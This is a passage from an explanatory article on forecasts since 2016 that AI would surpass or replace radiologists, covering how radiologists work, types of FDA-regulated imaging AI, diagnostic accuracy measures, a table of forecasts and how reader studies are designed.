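# Predictions that AI would surpass radiologists, and what happened

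## What radiologists do and what it means to surpass them

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to find disease and guide treatment. The images come from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and nuclear scans. A radiologist is a physician who interprets these images, reports on them and often uses them to guide procedures. From 2016 on, prominent AI researchers, investors and health executives predicted that software would soon interpret images better than radiologists, and some expected the profession to disappear. Testing those predictions requires knowing what radiologists do and defining "better", since two readers of the same images can make quite different mistakes.

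### From referral to report

A scan begins when a referring physician orders an examination and gives a reason for it. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body, asks in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* that the request include the patient's signs and symptoms. It also recommends including a specific question to help fit the examination to the case. Radiologists also help colleagues choose the test, which Radiopaedia's *What is a radiologist?* describes as weighing benefit against risk, with particular attention to needless radiation.

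After an MRI is ordered, a radiologist selects the protocol (the settings and image sequences) after considering the reason for the scan, earlier images and reports, the medical history and relevant laboratory results, according to *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams*. A technologist then operates the machine. An archive collects the finished images and builds a worklist for each radiologist, partly by specialty. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that a typical department performs more than 50 types of imaging study each day.

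The radiologist then reads the examination, which means interpreting it and reaching a conclusion. This can require information about the patient and earlier images as well as the new ones. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls in *Premature Autopsy* (2026) that in the first years of AIDS, a lung infection called Pneumocystis pneumonia sometimes left only a faint smudge on a chest X-ray. He remembers a chest radiologist who would call such a film normal in a heterosexual man of 50 and Pneumocystis in a gay man of 26. To judge whether a mass in the pancreas is cancer, a radiologist may have to compare today's CT with an ultrasound from four months ago and an MRI from two years ago, allowing for the differences between the techniques as well as the time that has passed.

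A radiologist does not know in advance which disease to look for. A CT of the abdomen for unexplained weight loss could reveal any of hundreds of conditions. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz cites a catalogue of radiological diagnoses with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations. Most of them are rare. For this reason, Langlotz objects to comparisons that test software against doctors on only one or a few diseases.

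The reading ends in a report, and the American College of Radiology suggests that it describe the findings, compare them with any earlier examinations, answer the referrer's question and close with an impression: a specific diagnosis if possible, otherwise a list of candidates, and any further tests that would help decide between them. *Radiology reporting*, an essay by a radiologist, describes communication as half the job and suggests that radiologists fail at it more often than at interpretation. Some findings, such as a collapsed lung or a badly misplaced tube, cannot wait for the written report, so the radiologist has to make sure that the treating doctor hears of them in time, often by telephone. Colleagues also ask radiologists for opinions in corridors and at case conferences, sometimes without earlier images or a proper history available.

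Many radiologists also perform procedures with needles and catheters, which software that interprets images does not do. They take biopsies, drain fluid and give targeted injections, and a smaller group places stents in blood vessels or packs aneurysms with coils.

### Kinds of AI product

Most radiology AI products on sale find or measure only one or a few conditions in one type of image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as medical devices and sorts them largely by the type of output they produce.

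Detection software marks places on an image that may be abnormal. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software that does this for breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay. Under the agency's definition, the device is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Related diagnostic software characterises a lesion as more or less suspicious for cancer. The federal rule for this software, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, also leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician.

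Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. For example, if it detects possible bleeding in the brain, it can move that scan to the top of the worklist or send an alert. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* does not allow it to give the user any other information from its analysis. A good triage tool therefore gets an urgent scan read sooner, but the radiologist still has to find the bleed.

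Measurement software outlines organs or lesions and calculates sizes, volumes and similar quantities. A June 2026 US rule, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, covers such software when its maker has set out in advance how it will modify the product.

Report-drafting software is newer and comes closer to the radiologist's main product. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to First Read, which writes preliminary report text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds the FDA's review of a device but does not permit its sale. Harrison.ai received the same designation in November for software that also uses earlier images, past reports and the patient's history. According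 to the company's *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the device remains investigational, a radiologist edits and approves every report, and only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever gained marketing authorisation.

General-purpose models are large AI models that accept text and images and were not designed specifically for radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) noted that clinicians and patients increasingly show these models scans through consumer chatbots.

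A growing group of systems fits neither description, because they specialise in medical images but cover many conditions. In September 2026, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba and its hospital partners published DAMO RADAR, which checks 18 abdominal organs for 146 conditions. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), it learned mainly by matching CT scans to doctors' reports on them, which spared the developers much of the work of outlining lesions by hand. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Todd Hollon, 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies. It interprets whole examinations, answers questions about them and compares successive scans of the same patient.

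These systems make outdated one of the standard objections to radiology AI, that it works only on the narrow tasks it was trained for. Wachter tells of a demonstration in which a fracture detector found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone its makers had not trained it on. Many products on the market are still this narrow, but the most advanced research models are not, and broader models have begun to reach the clinic. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray detection tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

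### Measuring a reader

Nearly every comparison between software and doctors uses two measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader, human or machine, flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader clears. Altman and Bland (1994) pointed out in *Diagnostic tests 2* that neither measure gives the probability that a flagged patient is ill, which is what doctors tended to want to know. That probability, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is called the positive predictive value.

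Suppose that 10,000 women attend breast screening and that 60 of them have cancer. Two readers examine all the mammograms.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 93% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Cancers found, of 60 | 54 | about 56 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | about 4 |
| Healthy women flagged, of 9,940 | 497 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.8% | 5.3% |

Reader B finds about two more cancers than reader A but sends 497 more healthy women for further tests, or about 276 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Whether B is the better reader depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis does, how much the follow-up tests cost, how much worry and how many unnecessary biopsies they cause, and whether the clinic can see 1,050 women instead of 551. People can reasonably disagree about that trade-off, and different countries might settle it differently. B would clearly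 be the better reader if B found the extra cancers while matching A's specificity of 95%.

The share of correct answers doesn't show which reader is better either. A reader who cleared every woman without looking would be right about 99.4% of them, compared with 95% for A and 90% for B, but would find no cancer.

Even with reader A, nine in ten flagged women are healthy. Because the disease is rare, a small error rate among 9,940 healthy women produces far more flags than a high detection rate among 60 women with cancer. In a clinic where 600 women in 10,000 have cancer, reader A would flag 540 women correctly and 470 wrongly at the same sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value would rise to 53%, though the reader has not improved. (The chest radiologist in Wachter's story reasoned the same way informally, since a smudge is more likely to indicate disease in a patient whose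 risk is already high.) In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change. *Test accuracy and potential sources of bias in diagnostic test evaluation* explains that populations with more disease often differ in its severity and in the point at which patients are tested. A score from a test set with a high proportion of cancers is therefore an unreliable guide to performance in screening.

Many software systems give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a case counts as positive. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates this choice with a blood test for heart attack. With the cut-off at 80, the test catches every heart attack in the sample but correctly clears only 42% of the patients who have angina instead. A higher cut-off clears more of the angina patients but, past a certain point, misses some heart attacks. Readers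 A and B could be the same program with two different cut-offs.

To compare systems without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for human readers who rate their suspicion on a scale; in *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs*, the ratings ran from 1 to 100. DAMO RADAR's AUC on nearly 40,000 routine examinations averaged 0.913 across its conditions, so it ranked the diseased case above the healthy one about 91 times in 100. The AUC measures how well a system separates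 diseased from healthy cases, but not how many women a screening programme will call back, which depends on the threshold.

### Four claims in one prediction

Forecasts that AI will "surpass" or "replace" radiologists tend to run together four claims:

1. AI beats radiologists on a defined image task.
2. AI improves results in real care.
3. AI can read without a radiologist.
4. Health systems need fewer radiologists.

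In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform them within five years. He went directly from a prediction about performance to a recommendation about training, and the steps between the two need their own evidence.

Claim 1 is the easiest to test. Researchers give people and software the same images, with known answers, and compare the scores. Testing claim 2 requires following what happens when doctors and patients use the system. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published evidence on 173 products certified for sale in Europe along a six-level scale that separates the two claims. Level 2 is the accuracy of the software alone, which bears on claim 1. Level 3 covers whether radiologists diagnose better with the software, levels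 4 and 5 cover changes in treatment and in patients' health, and level 6 covers costs to society. Among the 421 papers that the team added in its 2023 update, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy and about 24% addressed level 3 or higher. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence. The search stopped in March 2023, before some of the largest trials appeared, but it shows what researchers had focused on by the time the boldest predictions were due to come true.

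A system can satisfy claim 1 and fail claim 2 because a doctor decides whether to accept its output. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive whom Knowable Magazine interviewed in 2026, asked how to ensure that radiologists accept the software's answer whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong. If radiologists ignore correct warnings or follow false ones, some or all of the software's advantage disappears.

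Claim 3 concerns autonomous reading, in which AI issues a result that no radiologist checks. Better average accuracy does not establish this claim. In the same article, Langlotz imagines a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. He argues that the tool still should not take over, because radiologists and the machine fail on different cases, so radiologists would catch some of the 5% that it misses. His argument is sound, but it assumes that the radiologist adds more correct findings than false alarms and that the gain justifies the expense. It is also compatible with partial autonomy, in which a program might safely clear plainly normal chest X-rays on its own while doctors read the rest. In a region with no radiologists, a program might be worth using alone even if it were somewhat less accurate than a radiologist.

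Claim 4 is about labour, and either it or claim 3 could be true without the other. A hospital could need fewer radiologists even if software never read scans alone, as long as the software let each radiologist read much faster. If software did read alone, the number of radiologists might still stay the same, because reading fills only part of their working time and doctors may order more scans when reading becomes cheap. Wachter expects the profession to shrink over several decades, but allows that the same number of radiologists may end up interpreting far more images.

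## The predictions, 2016 to 2026

### Hinton in Toronto

Hinton gave his advice about training radiologists at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference in Toronto on 27 October 2016. Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school, ran the event. About 600 people came, many of them executives, investors and founders, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). Hinton then worked for both the university and Google, so he had a professional stake in the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on many examples.

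The moderator, an investor, had asked four machine-learning researchers what their field would do next. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists now, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He reasoned that a network could get far more experience than a doctor. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." A doctor in specialist training quoted this qualification in The New Republic in 2024.

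That sentence moves the deadline from October 2021 to late October 2026, and retellings often omit it. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2025, opens with only the five-year prediction. In *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, Siegel and Schilling (2017) attribute to Hinton an October 2016 tweet that also mentions only five years. The longer deadline matters for the advice too, because a US doctor spends five or six years on radiology residency and further specialisation, so someone who began in 2016 would have finished at about the time of the earlier deadline. Hinton apparently thought that practising radiologists could cover the gap if the software took ten years.

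Hinton's forecast, as worded, was that AI would "do better" on images. He did not say on film that radiologists would be gone by any date, though his advice to stop training them makes little sense unless hospitals would soon need fewer. Listeners went further and heard a forecast about jobs. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's report, says he told students to avoid radiology because the jobs would disappear within five years, and describes this as a joke he often made. A contributor to the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took him to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements for a trained physician.

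The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. He now distinguishes the forecast, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice, which depended on many things outside it.

Hinton repeated the forecast to the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee for *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017), published in The New Yorker's issue of 3 April 2017. He compared a radiologist to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon animal, who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He again gave five years and again added, "It might be ten years." Counted from publication, the deadlines would be April 2022 and April 2027. The comparison is much bleaker than the forecast, since it implies that radiologists will lose their jobs, whereas radiologists whom software outperforms on images might still have jobs. Hinton also mentioned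 that he had said this at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well".

Money was probably not Hinton's main motive. In *A recipe to save lives*, a 2018 University of Toronto article, he said that his first wife had died of ovarian cancer, that his second wife had a different cancer, and that he had seen many of the failings of existing technology first-hand.

### Emanuel, Ng and Khosla

Two doctors made a similar prediction before Hinton that autumn. On 29 September 2016, the New England Journal of Medicine published *Predicting the Future*, an essay by Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician at Harvard, and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who had helped design the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" in "years, not decades".

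They argued that radiologists mostly interpret digital images, which anyone can feed into an algorithm. Huge collections of images and recent advances in computer vision would make machines more accurate than humans, and an algorithm performs as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. They expected diagnosis in general to take longer, about a decade, partly because doctors often cannot be sure whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis, while a tumour is either malignant or benign. They treated radiology as a series of yes-or-no questions, which fairly describes breast screening but not an abdominal CT for unexplained weight loss.

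Obermeyer and Emanuel also wrote that algorithms could already replace the second radiologist who reads a mammogram. They cited a 2008 trial of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots. In 2019 Langlotz cited persuasive evidence that such software had not appreciably changed radiologists' accuracy in practice. Obermeyer and Emanuel did set the condition that developers test their models on independent data from other populations or periods, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and look better than it is. Many later forecasts lacked this condition. The phrase "much of the work" leaves open whether they expected fewer radiologists or the same number doing something else.

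Emanuel was less guarded elsewhere. According to *Its Elementary Watson*, a set of slides for a debate among radiologists, he suggested in a 2016 keynote to the American College of Radiology that computers might replace radiologists in four to five years. The slides come from the other side of the argument, so his exact wording is uncertain. Later that year he and K. Chockley published "The End of Radiology?" in the college's journal. In the passages that Siegel and Schilling quote, Emanuel and Chockley call machine learning the most potent threat to the specialty and compare it with driverless cars, which they say went from scepticism to reality in ten years. They argue that reading a CT scan should be easier than driving because the image stays still and no deer runs into it. This comparison accounts for how fast a scene changes but not for how many things a reader may have to recognise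 in it. They also ask how long it will be before machines can read CT scans, but give no date in the quoted passages.

In June 2016, Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning project, told The Economist that a highly trained radiologist might be in greater danger of being replaced by a machine than the radiologist's own executive assistant. He gave no deadline, and the comparison could hold even if both kept their jobs for decades.

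On 15 November 2017 Ng announced CheXNet, a Stanford system for finding pneumonia, on Twitter. He asked whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs, then wrote, "We can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists" (quoted in BigDATAwire's *AI Excels at Detecting Pneumonia in X-Rays*, 2017). He stated as fact that software had beaten radiologists at one task, based on a comparison with four of them, and left readers to infer what this meant for jobs. Ng was one of the CheXNet paper's 12 authors and was promoting his own group's work.

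A month later he shared a letter from a doctor three years into radiology training who asked whether to quit. Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017) sampled the hundreds of replies. The technology investor Jonas Lamis expected AI to threaten senior radiologists within a decade, by the end of 2027. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist researching machine learning, disagreed, saying that many diseases are too rare to supply large sets of training images in the near future. He recommended interventional radiology, which uses images to guide procedures, to anyone wanting a guarantee.

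Ng's next announcement, in May 2018, was more careful. He reported that a system for bone X-rays matched the best radiologist on fingers and wrists but did worse on the elbow, forearm, hand, upper arm and shoulder. Synced's *Andrew Ng, Lior Pachter & Gary Marcus Twitter Joust on AI Radiology* (2018) recounts that the computational biologist Lior Pachter compared this with the CheXNet post and called the two contradictory. The posts concern different tasks, so both could be true, but the second makes it harder to draw a general conclusion about radiologists from a win on pneumonia. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected instead that four academics could hardly represent a profession.

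The most extreme forecasts came from Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems. A UCLA Health (2017) reference list includes a CNBC article about his views, dated 7 April 2017, whose title predicts that some doctors will be "obsolete" in five years. Accounts differ on which doctors he meant. According to AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist*, he said in a 2017 podcast that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Dworetzky (2019), in *Silicon Valley investor paints dire picture for future of radiologists*, reports a vaguer statement about some types of physician, including oncologists. Either way, the deadline was around spring 2022.

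By June 2019 Khosla had changed the date and strengthened the claim. In a keynote at another Creative Destruction Lab event in Toronto, he said that "radiologists are toast", that radiology "shouldn't be a job", and that anyone still practising it in ten years would be "killing patients every day". For that to be true by 2029, software would have to beat radiologists on average, and a radiologist who checked its results would have to make them worse by overruling it wrongly more often than rightly. Dworetzky adds that Khosla now thought the timeline would be "more like 15 years", or about 2034. Khosla's firm was an early investor in Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company that made radiology AI, so it stood to gain if hospitals believed him.

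### Forecasts that radiologists would remain

Some radiologists expected software to advance almost as fast as Hinton did, but concluded that their jobs would survive. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic gave a timetable in a webinar on 16 August 2016, ten weeks before the Toronto panel. According to *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?* (Ridley, 2016), he predicted that deep learning would be able to write reports on mammograms and chest X-rays within about five years. Within ten years, it would do so for most CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, for MRI of the head, knee and shoulder, and for several kinds of ultrasound. Within 15 to 20 years, computers would do most diagnostic imaging. Erickson thought that radiologists would then spend more time with patients and on procedures, and would help predict disease and guide treatment. His forecast is the easiest of the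 early ones to check because he named the examinations.

Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, debated Erickson at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) on 30 November 2016. Siegel thought AI's success with photographs of cats and dogs was a poor guide to how it would do with medical images, which hold far more information. According to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), he predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years, and that computers would write preliminary reports but not final ones. Erickson answered the point about slow regulators by predicting that the money flowing into deep learning would bring political power. By the end, they agreed that computers would take over many of the tasks radiologists then performed. Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital also predicted that AI would strengthen the profession,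 in a lecture at the same meeting summarised in RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016).

Siegel gave his reasons the following year, in reply to a Portuguese trainee who had asked whether radiology was still worth choosing. Software had learned to recognise everyday objects from enormous collections of labelled pictures, and radiology had nothing comparable. One of the better public sets had labels for about 1,000 cases, and only for lung nodules. Diagnosing from a scan also takes background knowledge that computers lacked. He doubted that anything short of general AI, which he put at 20 to 100 years away or more, could replace a radiologist. Even if somebody sent a perfect radiology robot back from the future to 2017, he wrote, assembling the data and tests for regulators could take up to 20 years. He and Stephen Chan repeated the forecast in the British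 Journal of Radiology in 2019, arguing that technical, regulatory and legal obstacles would rule out replacement for two decades and beyond.

Siegel's case depended heavily on the state of the technology in 2017. The shortage of labelled images, for example, matters less now that systems like DAMO RADAR can learn from existing reports. His point about regulators, however, does not depend on the software's abilities.

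Not all radiologists shared these forecasts, but Robert Schier, a neuroradiologist at a Californian imaging company, expected that in 10 to 20 years a machine alone would read most studies and send the results straight to the referring physician, according to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*.

Economists and journalists with no stake in the specialty reached conclusions closer to Siegel's, using different arguments. In June 2018 *AI, radiology and the future of work*, a leading article in The Economist, accepted that machines might eventually become clearly better than radiologists at analysing images. It gave three reasons to expect that radiologists would stay: AI would remain narrow for the foreseeable future; radiologists also choose examinations, confer on hard cases and discuss treatment; and cheaper reading would lead doctors to order more scans,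 as cheaper cloth had once raised the number of weavers. The article concluded that a trainee could "probably" carry on safely.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, gave a subsection of their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* to Hinton's statement. (Agrawal had founded Creative Destruction Lab, which hosted Hinton and helped AI start-ups, so this was not a sceptical outsider's view.) They treated AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and a diagnosis from an image as one kind of prediction. Judgement about what to do with a prediction should then become more valuable. In the passage that Gans reproduces, they list five jobs that humans would keep "at least in the short and medium term":

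- choosing the image
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps on the basis of information it does not have

The authors thought these jobs might go to radiologists, to other specialists, or to a new profession that combined radiology with pathology. Their forecast was that people would still work on medical images, so it would come true even if radiology did not survive as a separate specialty.

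Langlotz closed his 2019 editorial with the best-known counter-forecast: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." He expected software to take over tedious measurement and searching, and compared it to a pilot's autopilot. He dismissed the idea of a general AI replacing the whole profession as fanciful. To show that automation need not destroy jobs, he pointed to US bank tellers, whose number rose from 485,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002 while the number of cash machines grew almost sixfold.

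The slogan has no date, and it could be true even if most radiologists lost their jobs. If one radiologist with AI could do the work of three without it, radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't, and two thirds of the jobs would go. Langlotz disclosed a consulting fee from one AI company, stock options in four, and research contracts with GE, Philips and Siemens. These interests give him a financial reason to favour a future in which hospitals buy AI and keep their radiologists.

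### What Hinton said later

Hinton began to describe the technology more modestly in 2018, when he wrote about deep learning for the Journal of the American Medical Association while still working for Google. In his example, the computer is a tool for radiologists rather than a replacement. Two radiologists may measure the same irregular tumour slightly differently, which makes its growth hard to follow, whereas a computer would at least be consistent.

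In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038. If the magazine's summary is exact, he also lowered the target, since in 2016 he had predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now predicted, without giving a date, that "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, more accurately and much more efficiently.

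Hinton's 2016 wording partly supports this account. He predicted only that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and the reason he gave concerned learning from images. But his case for closing the training programmes assumed that radiologists do little besides interpret images, as he conceded in June 2026. He told an interviewer, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a job that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

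Hinton called the forecast "a bad prediction" in that interview and gave a second reason, that demand for health care is elastic. As AI makes interpretation faster and cheaper, doctors order more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. The Economist had made this argument eight years before. When asked, Hinton said he did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists in future.

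He was bolder about AI reading scans than in 2025, when he had predicted a partnership. He now said AI would eventually do nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted "in a few very tricky cases" while they continued other work such as discussing treatment. Again, he gave no date. He also remembered his original forecast as stronger than it was, saying he had predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. He played down the occasion, describing it as a hospital lecture that he had not considered public. He may well have said the same thing at a hospital, as he told Mukherjee in 2017, but the quoted version comes from a filmed conference panel.

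Writers keep citing Hinton's original forecast. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (November 2026), Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones contrasted it with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the forecast was about radiologists, not technologists.

### Hospital and AI executives in 2026

Mitchell Katz, a specialist in internal medicine, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, with 11 hospitals. At a forum held by Crain's New York Business on 25 March 2026, a decade after the first forecasts, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". His condition was that hospitals take on "the regulatory challenge". Both quotations come from Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

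In the arrangement Katz had in mind, software would read the images first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal. With the figures for reader A in the screening example above, they would see 551 of every 10,000 mammograms. Most of the saving would come from not having radiologists read the other 9,449, but the risk is that they would not see any cancers the software missed. Katz expected "major savings" and wider access to breast screening. He has an interest as an employer of radiologists, who have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown.

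Two other hospital chiefs on the panel supported him. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn system with tight finances, said that replacing radiologists would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network said the AI his hospitals used was "actually better than human beings". For women not at high risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That figure does not show that the AI is better than human readers, because if 30 women in 10,000 have cancer, a reader who misses one cancer in ten will also be wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 negative results.

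Radiologists responded within days. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, predicted that any attempt to let AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's own hospitals, asked management to "value healers over algorithms". On 12 April Jack Brunner, the radiology director of Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to lead, questioned the savings and doubted that the technology was ready. According to his figures in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, the department spends $9.2 billion a year and expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of the budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year. Ricky Hu, a radiology trainee in Vancouver who has also worked for ten years as an AI research engineer, replied to Katz in *DASH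 Commentary* that he expects human physicians to remain pivotal for the next 10 to 20 years (Hu, 2026).

Shortly before Katz spoke, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells general-purpose AI models, said in a podcast interview that AI had already taken over the core function of radiology and left doctors to concentrate on the human side of the job, according to Radiology Business. The magazine called this claim, which was about autonomous reading rather than job losses, false. It is also inconsistent with the detection and diagnostic products described earlier. Doctors also accused the head of the chip maker Nvidia of spreading false information about radiologists, according to The Times of India's *As CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says AI can replace*.

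### Forecasts and deadlines

The dates in the last column count from the month or year of the statement.

| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | Subject of the claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel, as opponents reported him | 2016 | Computers may replace radiologists | Jobs | 2020 to 2021 |
| Ng | June 2016 | Radiologists may be easier to replace than their assistants | Jobs | No date |
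| Erickson | August 2016 | Software can report mammograms and chest X-rays; then most common CT and MRI scans; then most imaging. Radiologists' role grows | Performance and jobs | 2021; 2026; 2031 to 2036 |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel | September 2016 | Machine learning displaces much of radiologists' work | Performance and work | "Years, not decades" |
| Hinton | October 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | Performance, with advice on training | October 2021, or October 2026 |
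| Siegel | November 2016 | There are more radiologists than in 2016 | Jobs | 2036 |
| Khosla | 2017 | Radiologists, or some physicians, are obsolete | Jobs | 2022 |
| Lamis | December 2017 | AI threatens senior radiologists | Jobs | 2027 |
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | 2018 | Humans keep five roles in the use of images | Work | "Short and medium term" |
| The Economist | June 2018 | AI does not make radiologists redundant | Jobs | No date |
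| Langlotz | May 2019 | Radiologists who use AI replace those who don't | Jobs | No date |
| Khosla | June 2019 | Radiologists who still practise kill patients; longer timeline for the change as a whole | Performance and jobs | 2029; about 2034 |
| Chan and Siegel | 2019 | Algorithms have not replaced radiologists | Jobs | 2039 or later |
| Hinton | 2023 | Deep learning reaches parity with radiologists | Performance | 2033 to 2038 |
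| Hinton | May 2025 | AI and a radiologist together interpret most images | Performance and efficiency | No date |
| Katz | March 2026 | AI can replace a great deal of radiologists | Autonomous reading and jobs | At once, if the rules change |
| Hu | May 2026 | Human physicians remain pivotal | Work | 2036 to 2046 |
| Hinton | June 2026 | AI reads nearly all scans; number of radiologists uncertain | Autonomous reading | No date |

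## AI and radiologists reading the same images

Most of the forecasters of 2016 and 2017 expected software to interpret images more accurately than radiologists within a few years. Researchers test this with reader studies, which compare software and radiologists on the same images. Since 2017, software has been more accurate in many reader studies and much less accurate in others. The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the cases, determine the correct answers and limit the information each side can see.

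### How researchers build a reader study

The most natural set of cases is a run of consecutive patients. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, ran an AI program on a year's worth of first-visit mammograms from an Australian screening service. Software can easily process thousands of images, but this approach doesn't work when dozens of radiologists have to read every case. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, a smaller set of 300 will contain about two. Researchers therefore add diseased cases until these make up a large share of the set, sometimes half.

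Adding extra cancer cases to a test set can leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but it changes the positive predictive value. It may also change how radiologists read. A radiologist who has seen cancer in half the cases has good reason to call the next doubtful case positive, and no patient is harmed if the call is wrong. A program applies the same cut-off whatever the mix of cases.

To compare software with radiologists, researchers need a reference answer more reliable than either. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but women whom the original radiologists cleared did not have one. If software flags a tumour that those radiologists missed, researchers with little follow-up data will wrongly count it as a false alarm. Waugh and colleagues reduced this problem by also counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result, and cancers found at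 the next round two years later. For many other conditions no biopsy exists, so researchers rely on an expert panel or the original reports.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI program with 1,258 trained human readers on 1,200 mammograms from the British screening programme. It scored the cancers both by breast and by lesion. Under scoring by breast, a reader can be right by accident, because marking a harmless spot earns credit if there is a cancer elsewhere in the same breast. Scoring by lesion requires the mark to be on the cancer.

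Finally, researchers decide what the readers may see. Many withhold the patient's history and earlier scans from both sides, which sounds fair but takes away information that radiologists normally use and most narrow tools (systems built to find one or a few conditions) cannot use at all. The main choices and their likely effects are these:

| Choice | Tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold history and earlier scans | AI | Radiologists lose more than the software does |
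| Ask about a single disease | Narrow tools | Nobody has to search for anything else |
| Take test images from hospitals that supplied the training data | AI | The software has learned those hospitals' scanners and patients |
| Compare with one average radiologist | AI | Difficult cases often get a specialist or a second opinion |
| Use multiple-choice questions | AI | The wording can give away the answer |
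| Treat the original radiologists' findings as the truth | Radiologists | Disease that they missed counts against the software |
| Keep only cases that experts can solve from the image | Radiologists | Disease that only software can detect drops out |

### CheXNet and its labels

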